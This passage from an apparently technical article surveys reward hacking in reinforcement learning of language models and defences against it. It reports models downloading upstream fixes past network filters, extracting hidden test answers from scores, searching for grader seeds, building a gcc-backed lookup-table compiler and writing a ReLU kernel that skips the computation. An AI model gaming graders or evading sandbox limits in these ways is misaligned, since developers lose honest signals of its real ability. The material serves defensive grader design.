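The simplest defence is to cut off the network entirely, as Xiaomi did for its coding tasks. With this and other safeguards, including zero reward for confirmed cheating, the share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout training. A complete block requires the developer to install everything a task needs in advance. General Reasoning disabled the network where it could, but in some environments the setup had to copy projects and install libraries, and some tasks required downloading packages or pre-trained models. The Qwen developers thought a complete block was "not reasonable" because agents need to read documentation and install additional packages.

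They blocked suspicious commands instead. Their filter refuses any command that contains both a link to a code repository and a word such as `git`, `curl` or `wget`, and tells the model why. After inspecting rollouts by hand, they reported that this effectively eliminated the cheating. As described, though, the filter wouldn't stop a model from installing a newer pytest, since that command contains no repository link. A short program could also get past it by assembling the link from pieces. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), which describes a system for training agents, lists both package installs and Python's networking libraries among the routes seen during training. Its developers responded by hiding the git folder and allowing connections only to approved services.

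General Reasoning's solution is finer-grained. All traffic from the sandbox passes through a proxy, a separate program outside the sandbox that forwards or refuses each request. The proxy can inspect encrypted connections, so its rules can refer to the page and the type of request as well as the site. Each sandbox has an ordered list of allow and deny rules, followed by ready-made rules for common package registries. The proxy refuses any request that matches no rule. It returns refusals immediately, with a reason, so that tools fail instead of hanging.

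The order of the rules matters. Go, a programming language, has a public server for downloading libraries, and that server will also supply any later commit of the project the model is supposed to fix. Copies of the project under other owners' names carry the same releases. For a Go task, the list might work like this:

| What the model requests | Rule that decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated Go library | Ready-made rule for Go | Allowed |
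| A later version of the task's project | Deny rule for the project | Refused |
| The same code under another owner's name | Deny rule for copies | Refused |
| The page on GitHub with the fix | Default | Refused |

If the general Go rule came first, the requests in the second and third rows would succeed. The developer has to know about the copies to write the rules that block them, so this defence takes work for every project.

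The rules can also change during a rollout. Setup runs with broad access, and the environment switches to the stricter list before the model's first command. The switch closes every connection opened under the old rules, because otherwise a download that began during setup could continue once the model was in control.

### Answers in the model's memory

A model may have seen the answer before training on the task began, in which case neither a clean sandbox nor a closed network will help. General Reasoning had this problem with forecasting and trading tasks, in which the model makes decisions about past events as if they had not happened yet. Its engineers treat any data from after the model's first decision as a leak. They can remove such data from the environment, but not from what the model learned in pre-training.

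In a cricket-betting environment, the model won 61.8% of its bets, while the betting market's well-calibrated odds implied 57.5%. Zarov and colleagues call this consistent with hindsight. Luck would be an unlikely explanation if the model made more than about 530 independent bets, because the 4.3-point difference would then be over two standard errors. However, skill at judging cricket matches would produce the same pattern. A developer could separate memory of match results from skill by comparing these bets with bets on matches played after the model's pre-training data ends.

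Bug-fixing tasks have the same weakness. In one of Gui's runs, GLM-5.3-Flash recalled that the video program FFmpeg had already received a fix for the bug, and tried to download the fix to check. Gui counts recalling a fix as honest work because the knowledge is already in the model, but *Shortcutting the Fix* lists training memory as a shortcut. Treating it as a shortcut is more useful for a developer who wants the reward to teach debugging, since a remembered patch earns full reward without any debugging.

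General Reasoning found a remedy for one simulator, in which the model runs a catastrophe-insurance business through historical storm seasons. It altered the storms slightly so that the model can't recognise the season. This works because the simulator can calculate the losses from an altered storm. A cricket match, by contrast, has only one real result, and if the developer changed its details, the grader would have no correct winner to check against.

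## What a model can learn about hidden tests from its score alone

A model can learn something about hidden tests from its reward, because the reward depends on them. This is true even if the developer has closed every other leak, so that the answers never enter the sandbox, network access is blocked, and the model has no memory of the task.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A pass or fail carries at most one bit, and less when the result is predictable. If only 1% of submissions pass, a result carries about 0.08 bits on average. If the grader returns how many of k tests passed, the score has k + 1 possible values and carries at most log₂(k + 1) bits, or about 4.4 bits for 20 tests.

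### Recovering 20 answers in 21 submissions

If a task has 20 hidden yes-or-no answers and its grader returns the number correct, a model can learn every answer in 20 submissions. It first answers "no" to everything and scores, say, 11, which means that 11 of the correct answers are "no". It then changes only the first answer to "yes". If the score rises to 12, the correct answer is "yes", and if it falls to 10, the correct answer is "no". The model tests the next 18 answers the same way and works out the last one from the total number of "no" answers. Its 21st submission can then be perfect.

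Each change reveals one bit, well below the 4.4 bits a score can carry, so a cleverer strategy would need fewer submissions. It would still need at least five, because four scores can't distinguish all 2²⁰ possible sets of answers. If the grader returned only a pass or fail for the whole set, changing one answer would nearly always leave the result at "fail", and blind guessing would take about half a million attempts on average.

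A policy could use the same trick on code by submitting a version of `sort_numbers` that sorts correctly but crashes on an empty list. If the score drops, the hidden tests include an empty list.

### The reusable holdout

Statisticians face a version of this problem when an analyst checks a model on a holdout set (data kept back to measure accuracy), adjusts the model, and checks again on the same data. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed that this can inflate the measured accuracy. They generated 10,000 random attributes and unrelated labels, so no classifier could truly beat 50%. Their simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the labels in both the training data and the holdout set, combined 500 of them into a classifier, and tested it on the same holdout set. The measured accuracy was over 63%.

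Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls the analyst's access to the holdout set. When the analyst asks for a measurement, such as a classifier's accuracy, the algorithm computes it on both the training set and the holdout set. If the two results are close, it returns the training result. The analyst could have computed that alone, so they learn only that the results are close. If the results are far apart, the algorithm returns the holdout result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It also adds noise to the cut-off for "close". Once the budget is used up, the algorithm stops answering.

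Until then, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the true value, no matter how the analyst picks the questions. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size n of the holdout set, as long as the number of questions that use up budget grows more slowly than n². The proof assumes that the holdout examples are drawn independently from the distribution the analyst cares about, and that the analyst sees them only through the algorithm.

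Dwork and colleagues also give a simpler argument that needs no assumption about the distribution. An analyst who receives k bits of feedback sees one of at most 2^k possible messages, so has at most 2^k possible next moves. If any submission chosen in advance would wrongly pass the test with probability at most β, one chosen after the feedback wrongly passes with probability at most 2^k · β. For example, a wrong function that is right on 90% of inputs passes 100 random hidden tests with probability 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. The bound rises to 2.7% after 10 bits of feedback, and after 16 bits it exceeds 100% and is no longer informative.

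### The Ladder

Machine learning competitions have the same weakness, because entrants can submit repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that requires no knowledge of the problem. The entrant submits k random lists of yes-or-no labels, keeps the lists that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each label. On a leaderboard with n labels, the vote beats chance by order √(k/n), but it does no better than chance on other data. Rounding the scores doesn't stop the attack unless the rounding is coarser than about 1/√n.

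The Ladder publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin η, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a suitable margin, the published score stays close to the true score of the best submission so far. The error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of hidden test examples, so it grows only with the logarithm of k. No method can guarantee an error below order (log(k)/n)^(1/2).

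The proof bounds the number of bits that the replies can reveal. Scores run from 0 to 1, so an entrant can improve by η only about 1/η times, and every other reply repeats the previous one. With η = 0.1, a thousand submissions reveal at most 184 bits, while a thousand ordinary scores rounded to the nearest 0.1 could reveal up to 3,459.

The guarantee covers only the best score so far, so an entrant can't use it to judge how good each new submission is. In its simplest form, it also assumes one account per entrant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant has.

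### What carries over to training

A policy in training is like a contest entrant with thousands of accounts. Each rollout gets its own score, usually without access to the others' scores, but every score changes the same weights. When a task repeats in a later epoch (a pass through the training tasks), the policy starts from weights that earlier scores on that task have already changed.

Over many attempts, scores can give a model enough information to determine a hidden test's answers. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of adapting large models by training small add-ons, describes a run on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each. At one bit per attempt, the model received at most 320,000 bits, or 32 per problem, which is more than enough to specify 20 yes-or-no answers. The model also had room to store this information, since even the smallest add-on the company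 trained had about 3 million parameters.

These few bits can also have a large effect. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post, argues that reinforcement learning works with so little information because all of it is about success at the task, unlike most of what a model learns from predicting text. The post assumes a correct reward, but the argument applies equally to a faulty one.

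The mathematical guarantees apply poorly to hidden tests because developers often choose the tests for their awkward cases, rather than drawing them independently at random, and because there are far too few of them. Under the theorem's constants, Thresholdout would need about 1.7 million holdout examples to answer 1,000 questions to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues' experiment used looser settings and worked with 10,000 examples, but a programming task may have only 20 hidden tests.

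On the other hand, the theory allows for an analyst who remembers every reply and designs each question to learn as much as possible. Training involves no such planning, so it can find a hidden answer only if the policy sometimes produces that answer anyway.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a small model learned wrong answers from its score alone, but only ones it already guessed occasionally. The researchers trained it on a single problem whose stored answer, 12.8, is slightly wrong. The true value is about 12.7, which the model gave in 57.8% of samples before training, compared with 6.3% for 12.8. The model received only a score for whether its answer matched, yet within 100 steps of 1,024 attempts each it was giving the stored answer nearly every time. When the researchers changed the stored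 answer to 4, which the model already gave occasionally, it learned that too. When they used 929725, which the model had practically no chance of guessing, it never learned the answer.

Learning the wrong answer also lowered performance on a separate mathematics test. The model trained towards 4 scored 57.0%, while the model trained towards 929725, which had received almost no reward, scored 64.4%.

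### Rewarding a word the prompt never mentions

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tests deliberately whether a model can find a hidden rule through its reward. The company, which hosts reinforcement learning runs, asked a model to write short texts under rules that a program can check. One prompt wanted five sentences about exercise, all in lowercase, without commas, and with the word "energy" at least twice. The reward was

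(1 − w) · visible + w · hidden

where the visible part scored the stated rules, the hidden part was 1 if the text contained a secret word such as "silver", and w set the weight of the secret. Most experiments used Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, for 100 training steps.

In one series, the prompt asked only for a story about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word:

| Secret word | Share of stories with it before training | Steps until half had it |
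|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Prime Intellect concludes that rarity only delays a hack and never makes it safe. The lowest figures are rough because they correspond to one, two and three appearances in 640 stories. The conclusion should also be limited to behaviours that appear during the run, since some, such as 929725, are too rare to do so.

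In a second series, the prompt and the secret word ("silver") stayed the same, and only the scoring of the visible rules changed:

| Scoring of the visible rules | Visible score during training | Steps until half the texts had "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Every rule must pass | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
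| Average over all rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The update formula explains most of this. When every attempt gets the same visible score, that score cancels out of R − b, and only the secret word separates good attempts from bad ones. When the visible scores differ, they account for part of each update, and the word spreads more slowly. But it doesn't explain the last two rows, where the word spread faster in the run with the larger visible improvement.

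Two attempts to discourage the secret word, "silver", backfired. The first added a rule against words containing the letter "v". This made a high visible score harder to reach, and the model took up the secret word more readily. The second told the model not to write about metals, and it reached the hack at step 41 instead of step 64. With the same instruction, a 3-billion-parameter model reached it at step 53 instead of 66. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals primed the models to write "silver", though this effect may well be weaker in large models. When the models were told they could optimise for any scoring pattern, the smaller one hacked at step 51, but the larger one didn't within the 100 steps.

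Prime Intellect therefore describes reward hacking as a problem of training dynamics as well as specification. A hack emerges when it varies between attempts, the model already produces it occasionally, and the intended task doesn't dominate the update. These conditions help predict when a hack will appear. But the hack reached the halfway mark within 100 steps under all five scoring schemes, so a well-chosen difficulty only delayed it, at best by a factor of two, while removing the reward for "silver" would have prevented it.

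### Giving away less

A developer can make the feedback coarser by giving reward only when every hidden test passes. This defeats the search that changes one answer at a time, but it also removes most of the signal for honest learning. If a policy solves a task in 1% of attempts and makes eight attempts, all eight fail 92% of the time, and the policy learns nothing from them. A count of passed tests would still distinguish an attempt that passed 15 from one that passed 12. In Prime Intellect's first row, the secret word also spread fastest under the scheme that required every rule, which suggests a further drawback.

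The Ladder would be even worse as a reward, because most attempts would receive the same repeated score and the policy would learn only from the rare attempt that set a record. A better compromise is to give partial credit for the visible tests, which the policy can read anyway, and a single pass or fail for the hidden ones. A lookup table of the visible answers would still earn the partial credit, so the hidden result has to make up most of the reward.

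Repeating each task fewer times also limits how much the scores can reveal about its hidden tests. With eight attempts per epoch, a task produces 160 scores over 20 epochs, but only eight in one epoch. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, used the 20-epoch schedule for mathematics problems. After the fifth epoch, success on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while success on other problems stayed at about 72%. Learned answers could explain some of that gap, but so could other kinds of overfitting. The danger is clearer in forecasting, where each answer is a single yes or no. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used each question only once because on a second pass the model "learns the future".

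Repeats have benefits, however. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small models on puzzles in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the model has to switch to another. One of ten runs learned to switch when each of the 400 puzzles was shown once, while all ten did when the same puzzles were shown eight times. In similar runs with repeats, the models also improved on new puzzles. Each repeat gives a rare success or a rare hack another chance to occur and be reinforced, so cutting repeats slows the learning of both. Cutting them makes most sense for tasks with short, guessable answers, where a few dozen bits are enough to reveal everything.

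Rotating the tests lets a developer keep the repeats. If 100 hidden tests are split into five sets of 20 and each epoch uses a different set, the policy has five times as many answers to learn as with a single set, and it gets feedback on each set a fifth as often. Attempts that are compared with one another in an update should be scored on the same set, or some will score higher merely because their tests were easier. The developer can also compare the policy's scores on the sets used in training with its score on a new set of equal difficulty. If it does better on the old sets, it has probably learned something specific to them.

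Neither rotating test sets nor drawing new tests for each grading helps with a gap that all the sets share. Drawing new tests does make knowledge of specific past tests nearly worthless, because they are unlikely to come up again. The grader can also keep giving a detailed score, so the learning signal needn't get weaker. However, the grader must be able to work out the right answer to each new test.

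## Randomized inputs: testing on cases nobody could have prepared for

A grader with randomized inputs keeps no stock of hidden tests. It makes new ones every time it grades.

### Grading a submission step by step

For the sorting task, such a grader could look like this:

```python
def grade(sort_numbers):
    rng = random.Random(secrets.randbits(128))
    for _ in range(50):
        length = rng.randint(0, 30)
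        xs = [rng.randint(-1000, 1000) for _ in range(length)]
        if sort_numbers(list(xs)) != sorted(xs):
            return 0
    return 1
```

After the policy submits its work, the grader draws a seed, a number that determines a random number generator's output. It generates 50 lists, sorts each one with a reference solution (here Python's `sorted`), and gives a reward of 1 if the submission matches the reference on every list. It then discards the lists, but a developer can keep the seed in a private log and regenerate them to investigate a surprising result. In practice the submission should run in a separate process, because randomized inputs don't prevent tampering.

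As with rotated test sets, the grader should run the same tests on every rollout compared in an update. It should use one seed for all of them and draw it after the last rollout has finished.

The grader also has to keep the expected answers away from the running submission. *Kevin* (2025), a report on training a model to write programs for graphics chips, describes such a failure in KernelBench. Each of KernelBench's 250 tasks supplies a working reference program and asks for a faster one. The grader ran the reference program first, and the submission's output was then stored in the same memory, which still held the right answer. A submission that computed only part of the result therefore passed. The developers fixed this by running the submission first.

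Graders that measure speed run a submission several times and need a new input for each run. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another benchmark for graphics-chip programs, found 67 submissions (1.6%) that saved their results during the correctness check and replayed them during the timing. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, describe a sorting task with the same weakness. Its grader copied one array of 50 million numbers into all five timed trials. The agent they observed did not exploit this and wrote a genuine sorting program.

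### The odds that a wrong solution passes

By the formula given earlier for hidden tests, a wrong solution that is correct on a fraction a of the generator's inputs passes n independent tests with probability aⁿ. With a fixed hidden set, this formula becomes unreliable once earlier scores have shaped the solution. Drawing the inputs after submission keeps it valid.

| Share of inputs the solution gets right | Passes 20 tests | Passes 50 tests | Passes 1,000 tests |
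|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.5% | Practically never |
| 99% | 82% | 61% | 0.004% |
| 99.9999% | 99.998% | 99.995% | 99.9% |

A lookup table for sorting will almost certainly fail randomized tests, since it is right on only a tiny share of random lists. But a fault that affects one input in a million nearly always goes undetected, and it would take about three million random tests to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

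Such a fault can still be serious, because inputs that are rare in the tests may be common in real use. Suppose the generator drew 30 numbers from a range of a billion, and the submission sorted correctly but dropped repeated numbers. A list of 30 numbers has 435 pairs, and each pair has a one-in-a-billion chance of matching, so only about one list in 2.3 million contains a repeat. The submission would pass 50 tests 99.998% of the time. With the narrower range in the code above, about a fifth of the 30-number lists contain a repeat, so the tests would soon expose the fault. A developer can also add known awkward cases by hand, or use fuzzing to search for failing inputs.

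The formula assumes that a single failure reduces the reward to zero. If the reward is instead the share of tests passed, a faulty shortcut that is right on 90% of inputs averages 0.9, no matter how many tests there are. Suppose honest attempts solve the task 60% of the time and otherwise pass half the tests. With partial credit they average 0.8, less than the shortcut, so training favours the shortcut. If the grader requires a solution to pass all 50 tests, honest attempts average 0.6 and the shortcut averages 0.005.

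General Reasoning had this problem with a task to write a graphics driver. The expected result was failure in 93% of the visible test cases for compiling shaders (small graphics programs). The three best submissions scored 0.71 to 0.76, and about 80% of each score came from always reporting failure. The best honest driver scored 0.37.

All-or-nothing rewards make learning harder, so Zarov and colleagues mostly kept partial credit and corrected it for guessing. For tests with a yes-or-no answer, they used Youden's J, which is the share of valid cases accepted plus the share of invalid cases rejected, minus 1. A program that accepts everything gets 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and one that flips coins gets 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 on average. One cryptography environment had multiplied the two shares instead. That also gives 0 for a constant answer, but it gives a coin-flipper 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a simulated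 coin-flipper would have scored eight times as much as a partial reference implementation. Correcting for chance still leaves good shortcuts with high scores, since one that is right on 90% of both valid and invalid cases gets 0.8.

### Where the expected answers come from

A reference solution is the simplest source of expected answers, but it must be correct on every input the generator can produce, or training will reward copying its mistakes. It must also use little enough compute to run every time a submission is graded. If a task has several valid answers, comparing submissions with a single reference will reject some correct ones.

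The grader can instead check a property that only right answers have. A sorted list must be in ascending order and contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Both conditions are necessary, since an empty list is also in order. The grader in Shao and colleagues' sorting task checked the order and a checksum, a single number computed from the whole list. If a checksum were a plain sum, a submission could return [2, 2, 2] for the input [3, 1, 2], because it is in order and has the same total. Shao and colleagues recommend checking the complete output.

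A third source is a relation between the answers to related inputs. Shuffling a list shouldn't change its sorted version, so the grader can run the function on the original and shuffled lists and compare the results without knowing the right answer. A function that always returns an empty list also passes this test, so this kind of check works best alongside some tests with known answers.

For some problems, a random check has a proven bound on its error rate. The Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published an example in the 1970s. Suppose a submission multiplies two n × n matrices, A and B, and returns C. Repeating the calculation by the standard method takes about n³ multiplications. In Freivalds' check, the grader draws a random vector r, whose entries are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes only about 3n² multiplications. If C is right, the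 two results always match.

If C is wrong, then D = AB − C has some nonzero entry Dᵢⱼ. C passes only if every entry of Dr is zero. The i-th entry of Dr is Dᵢⱼrⱼ plus terms that don't involve rⱼ. Whatever those terms add up to, changing rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes the total by Dᵢⱼ, so at most one of the two choices can make it zero. A wrong C therefore passes with probability at most 1/2.

For example, suppose the correct product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]] and the submission has 51 in place of 50. The vectors (0, 1) and (1, 1) expose the error, but (0, 0) and (1, 0) miss it because they multiply the wrong entry by zero.

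With k independent vectors, the chance of missing an error is at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is below one in a million for 20 vectors. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, those 20 checks take about 1/68 as many multiplications as the full calculation.

This bound holds for every wrong C, however the policy chose it, as long as r stays secret until C is final. That makes it much stronger than aⁿ, where a depends on the solution and is usually unknown. But the bound covers only one product at a time. If a program multiplies most matrices correctly and fails on a few, the grader can catch it only by drawing a pair that the program gets wrong. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but graphics chips round their results, so a grader has to allow small differences, which can let small errors pass.

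### Guessing the seed

Anyone who knows the seed and the generator's code can reproduce every test. Shao and colleagues demonstrate this on a bandit task, in which a program repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and has to learn which is best. One agent hard-coded the seed 42. Another tried about 200,000 seeds and kept the one that reproduced the information shown in the first round. It used that seed to work out the hidden payoffs and chose the best option every time, scoring 1.0, compared with about 0.4 for a genuine solution. These were deliberate probes of the benchmark, so they don't show how often a model would do this unprompted.

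To stop such an attack, the number of possible seeds has to be too large to search. Drawing the seed late isn't enough, since a submitted program can search for the seed while the grader is running it. If a grader takes its seed from the clock, in whole seconds, there are only 86,400 possibilities per day. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, which is still feasible to search. A 128-bit seed from the operating system's cryptographic generator has far too many. For tasks like the bandit, a developer can also use one seed for what the program sees and an unrelated one for what must stay hidden.

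Models have looked for seeds without being told to. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on long engineering tasks and kept the seeds in a separate grader with no network connection. GPT-6.1 Sol searched twice for the private seeds to reconstruct hidden answers, but failed both times.

If a grader reuses a secret seed, the random tests become a fixed hidden set, which a model can gradually fit from its scores. Shao and colleagues note that agents overfitted reused seeds in this way during the construction of *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of day-long tasks.

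### Random inputs that are too alike

KernelBench drew its test inputs at random, but only from numbers between 0 and 1. One task was to speed up ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returned its input untouched, which is correct if no number is negative. Zhang, Yu and colleagues report in *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) that the program appeared to run 374 times faster than the reference. In the formula, a was 1, so more tests of the same kind would never have caught the error.

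Zhang and colleagues responded by testing each program on the original inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. The negated inputs exposed the ReLU shortcut. On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one of seven models had written a program that passed the original test but failed on one of these four sets of inputs. Some of these failures were honest errors, such as a program that used an unstable formula for variance, which was accurate enough on numbers below 1 but badly wrong when the inputs were three times as large.

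The four versions are fixed, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model could anticipate them. This would be easy for ReLU, because the numbers within each version all have the same sign. A program could check one number, return the input unchanged if it is positive, and otherwise compute ReLU properly. It would pass all four tests. It would also keep its false speedup, because the grader measures time only on the original version. Testing on inputs that randomly mix positive and negative numbers would catch it.

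Tests can also cover too narrow a range of input sizes. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) describes programs from Sakana AI's automated system that passed at the benchmark's sizes and silently failed at others. In a later re-examination, the average reported speedup on 200 KernelBench tasks fell from 3.13x to 1.49x. The proposed remedy is to draw sizes at random from the range the program should support.

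Testing only random sizes would have missed GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut, however. The program returned its input unchanged when the array was 4,096 by 393,216, the benchmark's dimensions, and computed ReLU correctly for every other size. A grader therefore has to test new values at the original size too. Zhang and colleagues vary only the values, because tuning a program to a known size is a legitimate way to make it faster. Varying the sizes and keeping them fixed are both defensible if the task description specifies which sizes count.

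On three KernelBench problems, no choice of inputs can distinguish a real solution from a submission that returns zeros without calculating anything, because the correct answer is always zero. In one of them, the program reduces each row to its largest value and then subtracts the average of that single value, leaving zero. Zhang and colleagues removed the problems.

The generator can also reveal the answer through a pattern that every seed shares. In one of Shao and colleagues' probes, the task was to work out from data which variables cause which others, and the generator always listed causes before their effects. Relying on this order raised a program's score from 0.018 to 0.639. Shuffling the variables would have disrupted this shortcut, but new random data would not have.

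Researchers training game-playing agents faced the same difficulty before language models did. To stop agents from memorising a sequence of moves, they used random starting positions, random repeats of the agent's last action and newly generated levels. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, show how a shortcut can survive such measures. They trained and collected agents for classic Atari games, with each action repeated at random a quarter of the time. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, and agents had learned to watch the paddle to judge where the ball was. When the researchers made the opponent stand still after hitting the ball, the agents played worse, although the game was no harder. The random repeats had varied the games during training, but the paddle had still followed the ball.

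### A compiler that looked up its answers

The clearest case from a real training run is a General Reasoning environment in which the model had to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into a form a computer can run. The sandbox included the test programs so that the model could try out its compiler. It also contained gcc, a standard C compiler, which the model's compiler needed for the last steps of building a program. The model could therefore use gcc to find the right output for every test program without writing a working compiler.

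The developers had foreseen lookup tables. Their grader retested each submission on altered copies of the programs, but the only changes were renamed identifiers (variable and function names) and different spacing.

One agent ran gcc on the whole collection and stored the outputs in a table. To look up a program, the agent's compiler removed the comments and spacing and replaced every identifier with the same placeholder. It then computed a hash, a short code that stands for the remaining text, and used it as the key to the table. The example programs below, which each set a variable and print it, show why the alterations had no effect.

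| Version of the program | Code | What the table's key depends on | Right output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | `int total = 6 + 1;` | `int ID = 6 + 1 ;` | 7 |
| Renamed and respaced | `int  q=6+1;` | `int ID = 6 + 1 ;` | 7 |
| Deeper rewrite | `int q = (0x6 + 1);;` | `int ID = ( 0x6 + 1 ) ; ;` | 7 |
| New program | `int q = 5 * 8;` | `int ID = 5 * 8 ;` | 40 |

The table matched all 518 altered programs, and the submission scored 1,247. The best honest score was 289.

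Zarov and colleagues then tried deeper rewrites, like the one in the third row. They wrote constants in a different form and added redundant parentheses and statements that do nothing. The table's miss rate rose from 0% to 98.6%, but a better table could undo these changes too. Any compiler discards redundant parentheses and converts `0x6` to 6 when it parses a program.

Zarov and colleagues therefore say the complete fix is to generate new programs for each build. In the first three rows of the example, the right output is always 7, so anyone who recognizes the disguised program can still use a stored answer. In the last row, the output changes, so the stored answer is wrong. Random inputs defeat special-casing only if they change something the answer depends on.

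Disguising an old test program is tempting because it takes little work. A renamed program has the same output, so the grader can reuse the old expected answer. For a new program, the grader needs a generator to write it and its own trusted compiler to determine the correct output. Even then, a submission that secretly passes each program to gcc will get every one right, so the developer has to prevent this separately.

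A middle option is to change the values in existing tests. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep building on their own code, uses official test suites that anyone can download. An agent could hard-code the published outputs, so the benchmark also grades some tasks on modified tests. For Ethereum, a blockchain platform, the modified tests use different account balances and computation limits, which change the correct outputs.

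Tests with new content catch ordinary overfitting as well as cheating. In OWE-Bench, Gemini 4 Argon hard-coded shortcuts for publicly known functions in seven attempts, and all seven failed the hidden checks. But Cole and colleagues found attempts to exploit the grading in only 1.3% of runs, while the finished work scored 18 points higher on the cases the agents could see than on the hidden ones. Some of that gap is by design, because certain tasks test whether a solution still works under different conditions.

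### Testing a model on a disguised problem

Renaming does work when a cheat depends on the names. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) applies renaming to logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, and labels each train as eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The usual grader applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and checks the labels.

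A model can satisfy that grader by listing the answers, such as `train0` is eastbound and `train1` is westbound. Helff and colleagues therefore check the same submission a second time, after giving every train and car a new name. A rule about red cars still works, but a list that mentions `train0` fails because no train has that name any more. They count a submission as a shortcut if it passes the first check and fails the second.

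Out of 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 took the shortcut on 4 and the much smaller GPT-5 nano on 368. On the hardest 250, GPT-5 nano found a real rule for only 3% but listed the answers for 184, so its success rate under the usual grader would have been about 77%. Some submissions disguised the list as a rule, for example by calling a train eastbound if it contained any of several named cars.

Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in models that, as far as they know, were trained without automatically checked rewards. Two of the three Olmo models trained with such rewards also took no shortcuts, so this training doesn't always produce the behaviour. The third, Olmo 3.1, was trained with reinforcement learning for longer than its predecessor and took 13 shortcuts.

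A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence that the grader matters. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the usual check and the other with the renamed check. In the first run, the scores on the two checks began to separate around step 250. By the end, the model scored about 3.5 points higher on the usual check than on the renamed one, out of a maximum of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed close to zero.

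That result shows that the renamed check removed the reward for listing names, but it doesn't rule out every kind of list. A model could describe each eastbound train completely, by the colour, length and load of its cars, and join the descriptions with "or". Renaming leaves those descriptions unchanged, so as long as no westbound train fitted one of them, this list would pass both checks and the gap would stay at zero. The compiler's table worked the same way, ignoring the names and using everything else. New trains that follow the same rule would expose the list, because it would miss any eastbound train whose description it didn't already contain.

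## Fuzzing: searching for inputs that expose a wrong solution or a weak grader

Randomized inputs expose a fault only if the generator produces an input that triggers it. Fuzzing searches for such inputs. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines fuzzing broadly as repeatedly running a program on generated inputs that may be malformed, so plain random testing is its simplest form. More powerful fuzzers make new inputs by changing earlier ones (mutation) and use feedback from each run to choose which inputs to change next. The usual feedback is code coverage, a record of which parts of the program ran.

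Fuzzing has long been used in computer security. Böhme and Falk (2020) report in *Fuzzing* that Google had fuzzed software on more than 25,000 machines since 2016 and found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser. In a training environment, a developer can fuzz the policy's submission to find an input on which it gives a wrong answer, and can fuzz the grader to find a worthless submission that earns reward.

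### The fuzzing loop

For a submission, the loop looks like this:

```
pool = a few valid inputs
repeat until the budget runs out:
    pick a random input from the pool and mutate it
    if the new input breaks the task's rules, discard it
    run the submission and the reference solution on it
    if their outputs differ, report the input
    if the submission ran new code, or ran some code
        more times than before, add the input to the pool
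```

Security fuzzers can often detect bugs by checking for crashes, but a wrong answer doesn't cause a crash, so this loop needs a reference solution to compare outputs against.

Suppose the policy submits this function, in which `insertion_sort` is correct:

```python
def sort_numbers(xs):
    if len(xs) <= 8:
        return insertion_sort(xs)
    pivot = xs[0]
    smaller = [x for x in xs if x < pivot]
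    larger = [x for x in xs if x > pivot]
    return sort_numbers(smaller) + [pivot] + sort_numbers(larger)
```

It passes all five visible tests, since none has more than three numbers. For longer lists, it takes the first number as a pivot, sorts the smaller and larger numbers separately, and joins the results. Any other number equal to the pivot belongs to neither group, so the function loses it. A fuzzer that can remove, repeat, insert or replace a number might find the fault like this:

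| Input | How the fuzzer made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `[3, 1, 2]` | Took it from the visible tests | Outputs match |
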